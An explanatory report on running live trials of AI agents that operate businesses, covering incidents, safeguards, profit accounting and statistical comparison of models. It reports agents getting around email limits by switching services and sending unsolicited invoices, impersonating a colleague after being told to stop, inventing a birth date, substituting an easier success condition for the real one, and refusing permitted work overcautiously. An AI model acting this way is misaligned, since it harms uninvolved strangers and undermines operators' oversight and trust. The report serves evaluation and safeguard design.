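A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often other agents would do it. Mona, an AI agent, opened a café in Stockholm with human help. It also impersonated a second colleague after Andon Labs had told it to stop, so telling an agent once is not a reliable safeguard.

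An agent can have a clean record and still have a high failure rate. If six permit deadlines fall due in a year, an agent that misses 39% of its deadlines would still have a 5% chance of meeting all six, because 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05. Similarly, an agent that commits a breach on about 3% of refunds would have a 5% chance of processing 100 without one. Even these figures assume that cases are independent, but in one shop a single wrong note about refunds could cause the agent to mishandle all of them.

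Observing one business also can't show how well a human would have done in the agent's place. In May 2026, PYMNTS's headline was that business had "boomed" at Andon Café, while Landymore's was that the agent was driving it out of business. Both articles gave sales figures, but neither compared them with those of a similar new café run by a human, and new cafés often lose money at first. Petersson told Fortune in June that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent at running a vending machine. He may be right, but testing this would require putting a human in charge of a machine in the same kind of office.

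Publicity distorts the results further. Some visitors come only because an AI is in charge, and the operator has a reason to publish its most entertaining failures. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the company behind it. SFGate's reporter doubted that the experiment could yield proper results. That doubt is too harsh on a project that Andon Labs presents as a way to discover how agents fail, since one shop can reveal a failure that nobody had imagined. But it is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the shop's losses to judge whether AI can run shops.

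In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it was opening Pion, the platform it uses for its own businesses, to other people through a waiting list. It wants to see many more real-world experiments than it could run itself. If the people running those experiments kept comparable logs, evaluators could start counting how often agents forget a policy or sign someone else's name.

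## Running live trials with real money

Comparing models requires several agents that start with the same money and the same deadline. Observing one shop isn't enough, even for months. Two trials in 2026 compared agents this way, each for about three days. In August, Bottleneck Labs told seven agents to make as much money as they could. In MMM-Bench, which opened on 30 November, Andon Labs also wanted profit but set rules on how the agents could make it.

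### Seven agents and one instruction

Bottleneck Labs gave each of its seven models an unlocked Mac mini, a bank account with $300, an email address and an account with Stripe, a payment company that can also email invoices to customers. It told each model, "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

No customer paid any of the agents during the 72-hour trial. Together the agents made 27,053 tool calls, sent 2,797 emails, bought advertisements that appeared 76 times, and attracted 11 genuine visitors. The only income was $5 that the agent running Grok 4.5 paid itself. Almost every agent paused itself for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours without a break, so they worked for far less than 72 hours.

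The agent running Qwen 3.8 sold audits of public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It wrote free reports on several projects and emailed them, unsolicited, to the owners. When it reached the sending limit on its email account, it subscribed to another email service, Mailjet, and sent 113 more messages before Mailjet temporarily blocked it. It then switched to Stripe, which emails customers whenever a seller issues an invoice. The agent sent 50 invoices of between $49 and $599, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing.

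Qwen's reasoning addressed whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive, and concluded that billing the recipients for a deeper audit was "a legitimate sales action" because they had already had a free one. A general instruction to consider whether an action is acceptable might therefore have made no difference.

The Grok agent offered to rewrite job seekers' CVs. It took 373 addresses from a single Hacker News thread where people advertise for work. Some recipients answered "STOP", and one reported publicly that the emails were arriving about three times a day. When its email service capped its messages, Grok, like a model from another company, got around the limit by sending Stripe invoices, and noted that "this bypasses our email!" Its invoices came to $81, bringing the total for the trial to $12,431.

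Bottleneck Labs was keeping full transcripts, which included Qwen's explicit reasoning about switching to invoices, but the company learned of the problem from recipients who wrote in about the spam. All 50 of Qwen's invoices had already gone out when the company halted the run and voided them. It also halted Grok's run when it discovered similar invoices there.

Bottleneck Labs had seen a milder version of this in July, in the one-agent trial described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. That agent couldn't post on Reddit or get advertising accounts to work, so it repeatedly emailed people who were testing the app. It also spent $99.50 on a campaign that paid people to try the app and rewarded them for buying it. The company wrote that giving the agent an email address "might have been a mistake", but it gave all seven agents email addresses in August.

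Bottleneck Labs credited the Qwen agent with persuading a developer to recommend its service on the social network X in exchange for a free audit. The developer's post did not mention the free audit, and US endorsement rules can require people to disclose such a benefit.

### Fifteen companies with rules

In MMM-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and ran five companies, with $1,000 per company. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email. Faisal lists four rules: the agents could not approach people who had had no contact with the business (cold outreach), had to make refunds easy, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

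All 15 companies lost money. By Andon Labs' figures, the average loss per company was $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and Gemini made the other, so Astra ranked first without selling anything. Astra spent about $65 per company on advertising, although Faisal quotes Andon Labs' explanation that it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." An agent that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all three models. A new business usually has to spend money before it earns any, so ranking agents by profit after three days favors those that hardly trade.

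The models also handled paperwork and rules differently. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf and filed 21 requests for human help. It applied the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, in one case even though a Santa actor was available in time. Gemini completed tasks that the other two passed to a human, but it twice entered an invented birth date on a sign-up form and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity."

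Of these reactions, only Gemini's were dishonest. If the operator was happy for Astra to accept terms, its refusal was overcautious, but some operators would not want to be bound by terms that no human had read. An agent has no birth date, so the form needs the true date of the person responsible for the account. Unless the operator supplies that date in advance, an honest agent has to wait for a human and starts later than one that makes up a date.

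### Did the rules make the difference?

Faisal's account of MMM-Bench mentions no spam or unsolicited invoices. A plain ban on cold outreach may explain this, but the two trials differed in many other ways.

| | Bottleneck Labs | MMM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, with one business each | Three newer or different ones, with five companies each |
| Starting money | $300 | $1,000 |
| Computer | An unlocked Mac mini | Andon Labs' own platform for autonomous companies |
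| Main route to customers | Email | Google Ads, which produced every sale |
| Customer sales | 0 | 12 |
| Average loss, without model fees | $51 | $183 |

Chance alone could also account for the difference in conduct. Two of the seven Bottleneck Labs models sent uninvited invoices, and none of the three MMM-Bench models is known to have done so. If the rules had no effect and any two of the ten models were equally likely to send such invoices, both would be in the Bottleneck Labs group 47% of the time (7/10 × 6/9).

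Access to advertising may matter more than the ban. The agent in the July trial started spamming after its attempts to advertise failed, and the August agents reached hardly anyone through ads. The MMM-Bench agents could buy clicks from Google, so they had less reason to email strangers.

To isolate the effect of the ban, an evaluator would give the same models the same tools and budget, and impose the ban on a random half of the businesses. To avoid spamming anyone, the software could accept each message to a stranger and hold it in a queue that never sends. The evaluator would then know what every agent had tried to send, though not whether the messages would have sold anything.

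### The thank-you emails

AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, offers a closer comparison because its organisers changed a rule while the agents and their tools stayed the same. Its agents have their own computers and email accounts and usually get a new goal each week. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

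According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this summary, and the site marks it as possibly inaccurate. By Christmas Day one agent had counted 157 acts, but the summary mentions only one confirmed positive response. Instead of waiting for recipients to reply, the agents replaced the organisers' condition with one they could meet by themselves, which was that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and the message was in the Sent folder.

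The developer Dan Abramov then complained to an agent that spamming people was not a kindness and asked it to inform the others. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, replied "Stop." Rob Pike, a co-creator of the language Go, responded furiously on the social network Bluesky. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's public records to trace the email sent to Pike. Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address.

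On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents stopped, but some were already preparing contributions to strangers' software projects, and 37 minutes later the organisers banned those as well. This suggests that an explicit ban can work, at least for a day, where a condition on the goal had failed. However, the agents had also just received the complaints, which may be part of the reason they stopped.

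The move from emails to software contributions resembles Qwen's move from emails to invoices, so a ban should cover unsolicited contact through any channel.

### People who never agreed to take part

Willison objected that AI Village was taking up the time of people who had nothing to do with it. In November 2025 the project had reported that its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or fabrications, although the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Willison expected the agents to make mistakes and objected mainly that no human reviewed the messages, arguing that humans should still decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

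In a reply that Gizmodo called "breezy", Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, said that researchers need to let agents interact with the real world to see how well they handle tasks such as running a shop or organising an event. He accepted that the organisers should probably have changed the instructions when the agents began emailing charities. He expected the emails to have wasted very little time, but acknowledged that people had reacted more negatively than the organisers would have predicted.

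Binksmith is probably right about the time each person lost. Even the 2,797 emails in the Bottleneck Labs trial, at half a minute each, would have taken recipients about 23 hours in total. But Pike was angry about being thanked by a machine, and the email's length had little to do with it. An invoice can also cost its recipient money if a busy bookkeeper pays it.

US rules for federally funded research on people let an ethics board waive consent only if several conditions are met, including that the risk is minimal and that the researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise. Privately funded company trials usually fall outside those rules, but evaluators can still test their trials against these two conditions. Qwen's invoices fail both, since they put strangers' money at risk and an evaluator could have learned just as much about the agent's conduct by intercepting the invoices.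 The MMM-Bench customers, by contrast, clicked on an advertisement, chose to buy and could easily get a refund. They should still know that an AI runs the business, because some people would then choose not to buy.

An agent can also ask for permission, as the one in the July trial did before promoting its app to a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The group's founder agreed. When a bot check then blocked the agent, it asked the founder to post the message, and the founder agreed again. Asking is much better than spamming, but the founder gave informed consent only if they knew that an AI was asking and that the request was part of an experiment.

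AI Village now has a system that addresses most of Willison's objection. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that agents must request approval before they contact people or post on websites meant for humans. The organisers approve a request only if the message would be of substantial value to its recipient. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote to them first. The organisers introduced the system because agents often overestimated how much recipients would value a message, or didn't consider this at all.

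Human review has also worked in a business. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a vending machine agent that drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms, because a customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million. A human reviewer stopped the email.

Reviewing all 2,797 emails in the Bottleneck Labs trial at 20 seconds each would have taken about 16 hours, which is feasible over three days. A single refusal could have stopped emails to hundreds of job seekers. The evaluator would still see what each agent tried to send. However, approved messages would partly reflect the reviewer's judgment, so the evaluator should record every decision in the intervention log.

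### Setting up a trial

The operator should create a separate legal entity for the trial and put its name on the website and every invoice, so that anyone with a complaint knows whom to contact. A named human should open the accounts, complete the identity checks and state in writing which terms of service the agent may accept. The entity also needs enough money or insurance to pay claims, because customers gain little from suing a company that can't pay them.

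Each business needs its own bank account, and customers' payments should go into another account that the agent can't spend from until it has delivered the order. The 15 MMM-Bench companies took in $825.91 in total, so guaranteeing every customer's money would have cost very little.

A spending limit protects only the operator. Qwen had $300 to spend and billed strangers for about 41 times that amount. The operator should therefore also cap the total value of invoices, store credit and undelivered orders an agent can have outstanding.

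The sending limit should count people contacted by any method, including invoices, web forms and direct messages. Software should enforce the limit wherever possible. But as Willison pointed out, an agent that can use a computer freely could sign up for a new email account even after the organisers disabled the old one, so the agent also needs a written prohibition. The operator can remove much of this risk by requiring approval for every new account and controlling which websites the agent's computer can reach.

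The list of forbidden acts should include:

- contacting people who have not approached the business, unless a human has approved the message;
- billing anyone for something they did not order;
- inventing personal details or writing in another person's name;
- buying fake users, reviews or sales;
- opening an account or switching services to get around a limit.

Each rule should come with its purpose and a borderline example. If Astra had known that the delivery rule was meant to protect customers from long waits, it might have accepted more orders. A one-day rehearsal with all outgoing messages and payments held back would reveal some of these misreadings before they affected customers.

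Every message should disclose at the top that an AI wrote it, and give the operator's name and a human contact. This tells recipients where to complain, though it doesn't make an unwanted message welcome. The email to Pike included a notice that an AI system had sent it, but it also bore the name Claude Opus 4.5, and some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment.

The agent should decide each refund request first, and the evaluator should record the decision. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund or forgets to issue it, a human should pay the customer from the protected account within a day. The customer then loses no money, and the evaluator still learns how the agent would have handled the request on its own.

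Somebody also has to be on call, with the authority to freeze payments, messages and the website. The agents trade through the night, so a 77-hour trial needs about ten eight-hour shifts. When Andon Labs once left refund requests unanswered for more than half an hour, the agent acting as chief executive began writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and creating pointless tasks.

The evaluator should define in advance what the person on call may do. Faisal reports that MMM-Bench allowed no human help, but also that agents passed tasks to a human. The written rules should distinguish between opening an account that legally requires a person and advising the agent on its prices.

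### Stopping the agent

The operator should write the stopping conditions before the trial. Once it is running, they may be tempted to let a misbehaving agent continue, both to see what it does next and to avoid spoiling the comparison. The table gives a possible set of conditions for a small online business.

| Event | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| A provider blocks the agent or it reaches a sending limit | Hold all outgoing messages until a human has read the recent transcript |
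| The agent tries to bill someone who ordered nothing | Block the invoice and stop the agent |
| A stranger complains | Stop all outreach and find everyone who received a similar message |
| The agent uses a false identity | Stop the agent and correct the statement |
| Customers are owed more than the protected account holds | Stop taking orders |
| The person on call does not answer within 30 minutes | Freeze spending and outgoing messages |

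The condition about providers would have stopped both Qwen and Grok before they sent their invoices, because each turned to Stripe after reaching an email limit. Complaints arrive much later. If one recipient in 200 complains, an agent will email 200 people on average to reach the first who does, and it will keep emailing others until that person writes back.

Someone has to read the transcript during the trial to apply these conditions in time. Another AI model can do most of this reading, as Andon Labs' monitoring agents do, and alert the person on call. A monitor looking for attempts to evade limits could have caught Qwen's reasoning, which had described Stripe as "a legitimate workaround for delivery".

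If the operator stops a run for misconduct, the evaluator should keep the run in the results and report when and why it was stopped. Dropping such runs would remove the worst-behaved agents from the comparison.

### Repairing the damage

Bottleneck Labs voided every invoice and disabled the agents' email addresses and associated accounts. That prevents further harm, but a recipient who writes to a disabled address asking whether the invoice was real may get no answer. A human should keep reading the mailbox for at least a few months. The operator should also write once to each person who received an invoice, explaining that an AI sent it by mistake and that they owe nothing, and refund any money they paid.

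Customers with undelivered orders need the product or a refund, and anyone who received a false statement needs a correction. The operator should delete the addresses that an agent harvested, but keep a protected list of people who asked not to hear from the business again, so that the next trial doesn't contact them.

Publishing the transcripts helps other evaluators but can expose people the agent has already bothered. AI Village's public records contained developers' email addresses, which Willison redacted when quoting the records. The operator should redact such addresses before publication, and should also remove complaints from anyone who hasn't agreed to appear in the transcripts.

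## Measuring profit and operating performance

Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reported that a screen in the Stockholm café shows its revenue and bank balance in real time. Neither figure is the café's profit, which is the income it earned in a period minus the cost of earning it. Money often changes hands weeks before or after a business earns the income or incurs the cost.

### Why a bank balance is not profit

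Suppose a shop buys 100 candles at $6 each and sells ten of them for $15 each. Its cash balance has fallen by $450, but it has made a $90 profit, because it still owns 90 candles that cost $540. Accountants value unsold stock at its cost, or at what it will sell for if that is lower. The canned tomatoes that Willison described were worth almost nothing to the café from the day they arrived, because no dish on the menu used them.

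Equipment works in a similar way. A $3,600 coffee machine that lasts three years costs the café $100 a month, even if the café paid for it all in April.

Unpaid bills have the opposite effect on the balance. Andon Market sells some art on consignment, which means the artist owns each piece until a customer buys it. If a $200 print sells and the artist's share is $120, the shop's balance rises by $200, but the shop owes the artist $120 of that.

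A deposit that a café pays its landlord becomes a cost only if the landlord keeps it, and money that customers pay in advance becomes income when the café delivers what they bought. Mona's 300 prepaid coffees brought in $952, so the café earned about $3.17 each time someone redeemed one.

Some of the money in the account belongs to the tax office. Swedish restaurant prices generally include 12% value-added tax (VAT), so a café that charges 112 kronor for lunch owes 12 kronor in VAT. If customers usually return 5% of what they buy, a shop that sold $2,000 worth of lamps this month should also set aside an estimated $100 for future refunds.

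If an evaluator judges an agent by its bank balance, every dollar the agent owes and hasn't paid adds a dollar to its score. In a live trial, the evaluator should keep the books open for at least a month after the agent stops, and charge late bills and refunds to the period they relate to.

### The café's first weeks

In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. The newspaper also reported that much of the cash went on one-time set-up costs. Landymore concluded from the figures that the agent had spent more than three quarters of its budget on needless supplies, but supplies such as napkins and rubber gloves are unlikely to have cost $16,000.

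No published source breaks down the spending, so the table below assumes that $11,000 of the $16,000 went on set-up and $5,000 on stock and running costs. It also assumes that the figures cover half a month, that spending excludes any VAT the café can reclaim, and that Andon Labs paid the rent and wages separately. For the lease length, the table uses that of the company's San Francisco shop.

| Step | Change | Result so far |
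|---|---|---|
| Reported sales of $5,700 minus reported spending of $16,000 | | −$10,300 |
| Spread set-up costs (assumed $11,000) over the lease (assumed 36 months) and charge half a month, $153 | +$10,847 | +$547 |
| Count usable unsold stock (assumed $1,200) | +$1,200 | +$1,747 |
| Remove income not yet earned: 250 of the prepaid coffees (assumed) and two and a half months of the pastry deal | −$1,057 | +$690 |
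| Remove VAT from the remaining sales (assumed 12% on everything) | −$497 | +$193 |
| Charge half a month's wages for two baristas (assumed $3,900) | −$3,900 | −$3,707 |
| Charge half a month's rent (assumed to be $4,333 a month, a third of the deposit) | −$2,167 | −$5,874 |

The final loss of $5,874 is more worrying than the $10,300 loss in the first row. Most of the larger loss would never recur, but the café would lose roughly $5,874 every two weeks until sales rose or costs fell.

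The result depends heavily on unpublished facts. PYMNTS mentioned a deadline for a $13,000 deposit but did not say whose money paid it. If the deposit came from the café's budget, the café had spent only about $3,000 on everything else, and the first row should show a surplus of $2,700. If customers' payments went into the same account as the budget, the café must have paid out about $21,700 to have $5,000 left.

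Even the sales figure is uncertain. PYMNTS reported about $4,659 for the first two weeks, while Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* reported about $5,700. The dates may differ slightly, or one figure may include prepaid coffees or VAT that the other leaves out.

### How wrong small firms' figures can be

Economists have the same trouble measuring profit in small firms run by people. For *Measuring microenterprise profits*, de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2009) repeatedly surveyed the owners of very small businesses in Sri Lanka, asking for profit directly and also for revenue and expenses. They gave account books to randomly selected firms and sent research assistants to observe firms at random times, 15 or 16 times in a month.

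De Mel and colleagues found that asking business owners for their profit gave a more accurate answer than subtracting reported expenses from reported revenue. They concluded that owners under-reported revenue by about 30%. A firm with $1,000 in revenue and $700 in costs earns $300, but if its owner reports only $700 in revenue, the calculated profit is zero. When owners kept account books, the revenue and expenses they reported changed significantly, but the profit they reported did not.

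Profits that owners stated directly were also higher. A World Bank summary attributes much of the gap to owners who paid for stock in one period and sold it in another, or who mixed business and household consumption.

An evaluator shouldn't measure an agent's profit by asking the agent, as one might ask a shop's owner. A shopkeeper knows roughly how much money the shop leaves for the family to live on and can check the books against that. An agent has only its records, and Anthropic's Seymour Cash got a simple subtraction wrong when it reported revenue. Two causes of error in shopkeepers' accounts also affect agents. Agents buy supplies such as napkins months before anyone uses them, so a purchase may be recorded in a different period from its use. An operator may also pay the agent's staff from its own account, which mixes its finances with those of the business.

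Counting stock solves the timing problem. Researchers later tried using electronic tags for this in Sri Lanka. The tags cost 22 cents each, plus $8,600 for equipment and software, and a World Bank blog post described the technology as a letdown. In a single café, one person can count the stock by hand in an hour.

### Costs that tests leave out

The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial started with $2,100.00 between them and ended with $1,740.20, a loss of about $360, or $51 per agent. Bottleneck Labs also spent around $2,800 on inference, the computation that produces a model's output. That is about $400 per agent, more than the $300 each had to trade with. Including inference raises the average loss to about $450.

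Bottleneck Labs reported a loss of $447 from its one-agent trial in July, but the balance fell by only $99.50. The other $347.50 presumably went to inference. If so, inference for that agent cost about an eighth as much as for the seven August agents combined, although it processed more text than they did. Prices differ between models, and providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed, so an evaluator needs the actual bill to determine inference costs.

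Those prices also change quickly. *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled* (Stan, 2026) describes companies struggling with their spending on tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for. If both figures in the headline cover the same companies, their token use grew about 150-fold. An evaluator should publish token counts as well as costs, so that readers can recalculate the profit at later prices.

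Andon Labs did not publish the inference costs for MMM-Bench. GPT-6.2 Astra finished ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 by $114 per company, so a moderate difference in inference costs could widen or reverse that lead.

Human labour is often missing from the accounts as well. Andon Labs guarantees the pay of the San Francisco shop's two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). If Luna's accounts leave out their wages, the shop's finances look much better than they are. Smaller amounts of help can matter too. If each of Astra's 21 requests for human help took 15 minutes at $40 an hour (both assumed), the help would cost $210, or $42 per company. Including it would raise Astra's average loss from $89 to $131.

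A human supervisor's pay is harder to classify. It is a business cost if any sensible operator would have someone on call, but a cost of the test if the supervisor is there only to collect data for the evaluator.

The evaluator should price software and equipment that the agent gets for free at what another operator would pay. Assuming a Mac mini costs $600 and lasts three years, it adds only $1.64 to the cost of a 72-hour trial. Access to a platform like the one Andon Labs built for its own agents could cost much more.

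Free publicity is probably the largest hidden subsidy at the café. Qahwa World estimated that the café had 50 to 80 customers a day in its first weeks, but Tuutti reported that by November it made fewer than ten sales on most days. The change of model, the season and the food may have contributed to the decline. At an assumed $3 of advertising per visitor, attracting 65 people a day would have cost $195, about half the café's average daily sales at the time. The evaluator can report profit with and without deducting this amount, since a second café run by the same agent wouldn't get the same attention.

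### What to compare profit with

The simplest baseline is inaction, the result if the agent had done nothing, and it depends on the business. An idle online company keeps its starting money, but an idle vending machine in Andon Labs' simulation uses up its $500 in 250 days. An idle shop with a lease still owes rent, so if rent is $7,500 a month, an agent that loses $5,000 a month is doing better than inaction.

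All fifteen MMM-Bench companies did worse than inaction. The figures below come from the individual results that Andon Labs published, without inference costs.

| | Smallest loss | Middle loss | Largest loss | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | $0 | $0 | $0 | nothing spent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18 | $64 | $254 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95 | $134 | $503 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130 | $273 | $311 | $0.09 |

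Ten of the companies sold nothing. Their losses equal their spending, so ranking those ten by profit only shows which spent the least.

Doing nothing can be the right decision, but a manager should have a reason for it. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra concluded that doing nothing paid best, and Andon Labs said this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. The evaluator should check the transcript for an estimate of what a click costs, how many clicks it takes to make a sale and what each sale earns. An agent should get credit for stopping if it relied on a reasonable estimate, but not if it merely expected to fail.

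Claude's results can illustrate such an estimate. Claude took in $697.91 and lost $1,013, so it spent about $1,711, or $156 for each of its 11 sales. The average sale brought in $63. Faisal reports that 1.7% of clicks on Claude's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same spending would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, still slightly less than the amount spent.

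Whether that spending was a mistake depends partly on whether customers would return after the trial. Claude's company Rescheck Desk, which sold energy-code reports to builders, spent about $113 per customer and received $79 from each on average. If 42% of those builders ordered once more, at the same price and no extra cost, the company would break even. Another of Claude's companies, Same Day Funeral Programs, spent about $420 per customer and received $169 from each, and its customers are much less likely to need a second order soon. Profit over a 77-hour trial doesn't capture this difference, which could be measured only if the trial ran long enough for customers to return.

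A simple rule is a more demanding baseline than inaction. For an online company, the rule could be to stop after spending $50 without a sale. Eight of the ten companies that sold nothing lost more than $50, and the rule would have cut the ten companies' combined loss from $1,559 to $448. It might also have closed some of the companies that did make sales before their first one. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing any results, because it is easy to find a rule that performs well once the results are known. In AutoVend, a rule-based stocking policy beat four of the five models.

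A human baseline should give several people with relevant experience the same money, tools and time as the agent. If the agent's inference counts as a cost, their pay must too. Someone who works 40 of the 77 hours at $20 an hour costs $800, and the starting budget is only $1,000. The Bottleneck Labs agents cost about $5.60 an hour in inference, although they were paused for most of those hours. An agent could therefore sell less than a person and still be the better choice for an operator.

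### Signs of trouble before profit falls

Profit can look healthy for weeks while a business is failing. If a café's agent forgets to order bread, the café saves the money that day, and the lost customers reduce its bank balance only later. Operating measures can show the problem sooner, but an agent can improve most of them without running the business better.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
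|---|---|---|
| Stock-outs | Share of opening hours in which an item on the menu was unavailable | It falls if the agent orders far too much |
| Waste | Cost of stock thrown away or unusable, as a share of all stock bought | Tins and napkins never spoil, so nobody throws them away |
| Late deliveries | Share of orders that arrived after the promised date | The agent can promise later dates |
| Response time | The typical wait for a useful answer, and the wait of the slowest tenth | A quick answer can be false |
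| Refund rate | Refunds paid as a share of sales, alongside requests refused | It falls if the agent refuses valid claims |
| Repeat customers | Share of customers who buy again within 30 days | Office staff may have no other shop nearby |
| Months of cash left | Balance minus debts, divided by the average monthly fall | The operator may be paying some of the bills |

An evaluator should look at stock-outs and waste together. The café ran out of bread on some days and over-ordered it on others, so a monthly average of bread in stock could have looked normal.

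Small costs can also be an early warning when the evaluator compares them with sales. Mona wasted $106 on delivery fees in 48 hours. By PYMNTS's figures, the café was taking in about $333 a day, so the fees equalled about 16% of two days' sales.

Months of cash left is the most urgent of these measures, because a business that can't pay its staff has to close even if it would have made money in the end. Andon Market's balance fell from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months, or $8,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining money would last seven and a half months if the business owes nothing. The café had $5,000 left in May, which would have lasted less than two weeks on the assumptions in its table if it had been paying its own rent and wages. It was still open in November, so either Andon Labs was covering some of its costs or the assumptions are too pessimistic.

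## Separating the agent's contribution from luck, tools and human help

GPT-6.2 Astra finished first in MMM-Bench, and an operator choosing a model would want to know whether it would do so again. Each model's average comes from only five companies, and Andon Labs' individual results show that companies run by the same model performed very differently.

| Model | Result of each company | Average | Standard deviation |
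|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 | $95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 | $171 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 | $73 |

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one company's result and the model's average.

### Luck in the ranking

Before rounding, the gap between Astra and Claude is $113. Its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if Andon Labs repeated the trial many times, is:

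√(171²/5 + 95²/5) ≈ $88

The gap between Astra and Claude is about 1.3 standard errors. With so few companies, it would need to be about 2.4 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from a $99 lead for Claude to a $325 lead for Astra, so the trial doesn't establish that either model is ahead.

Shuffling the results gives nearly the same answer without the formula. There are 252 ways to assign the ten results to the two models, five each. In 64 of them, or 25%, the averages differ by at least $113, so a gap of that size would not be unusual between two equally good models.

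Same Day Funeral Programs, which lost $503, accounts for much of the gap. Without it, Claude's average loss would be $128 and the gap only $38. An evaluator has no good reason to leave that company out, but the ranking shouldn't depend so heavily on one business idea.

The evidence for the $167 gap between Astra and Gemini is stronger. Its standard error is $54, and only four of the 252 ways to split those ten results into two groups of five (1.6%) give a gap as large. However, comparing three models means testing three pairs, which raises the chance of finding a fluke. A simple correction for this multiplies the 1.6% by three, giving 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold. A single test of whether the three models differ gives 12%, partly because it assumes that all three vary equally, while Claude's results vary so much. The third gap, $54 between Claude and Gemini, is smaller than its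 standard error of $83.

Astra probably lost less than Gemini for reasons other than luck, but they made only one sale between them, so the difference is mostly in how much they spent. These calculations also treat the five companies as independent, although they all bought Google advertisements in the same 77 hours before Christmas. Faisal called the market "holiday-skewed", and a model that is good at selling Santa bookings might do worse in February.

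### How many companies a trial needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. If the true gap between Astra and Claude is $113 and their results vary as much as they did here, the number of companies per model is:

7.85 × (171² + 95²) ÷ 113² ≈ 24

The 7.85 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the gap and allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm. With five companies per model, the chance of detecting the gap was only about 20%.

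Forty-eight companies would need $48,000 in starting money but would lose only about $7,000 of it at the same average loss. If the true gap were half as large, the trial would need about 94 companies per model.

An evaluator could use fewer businesses by giving both models the same business ideas and comparing the results idea by idea. If the two results for an idea had a correlation of 0.5, about 14 ideas would be enough. But the trial would no longer test whether a model can choose a good idea, which may be the most valuable thing an agent does for a new company.

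This calculation requires more than one business per model. Bottleneck Labs gave each of its seven models only one, so nobody knows how much any model's results would vary from one business to the next.

Simulations have the same problem on a smaller scale. On Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard in September 2026, Claude Opus 5's average was $245 higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, a difference far smaller than the margin of error on either average.

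### What studies of chief executives found

Management researchers have argued for over 40 years about how much of a company's performance is due to its chief executive (CEO). They usually start with return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of what the company owns, for thousands of company-years. They then remove the differences between calendar years, industries and companies, and count the remaining variation that coincides with a particular CEO's time in office as the CEO effect.

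In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) kept the real list of companies and CEOs but replaced the profits with random numbers, so the CEOs could have had no effect. Variance decomposition still attributed an average of 13.3% of the variation to CEOs. With the real profits the figure was 17.7%, so Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

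The method finds an effect in random numbers because most CEOs serve only a few years, and the average of a few random numbers is rarely zero. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 CEOs. Fitting an average for every CEO as well as every company adds 2,228 averages. On random data, these should account for 2,228 ÷ 20,347, or 11.0%, of the variation, which matches what Quigley and Graffin measured.

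They argued that subtracting this figure was the wrong remedy. After a standard correction for the number of averages, the CEO effect was 13.0% in the real data and zero in the random data. They then used multilevel modelling, which estimates how much CEOs differ overall without treating each CEO's average as exact. This gave an effect of 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

That is a good answer to the problem of random numbers, but Quigley and Graffin acknowledged that it doesn't deal with luck that lasts for a CEO's whole tenure. Mary Barra, for example, inherited the recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. Quigley and Graffin expected this kind of good and bad luck to cancel out across many CEOs. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable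 from luck, whichever method is used. Quigley et al. (2021) still saw growing evidence of a meaningfully large effect.

The dispute is hard to settle because each CEO has only one career and runs one company at a time. An evaluator can put the same model in charge of many randomly chosen companies at once, which would average out most of that lasting luck.

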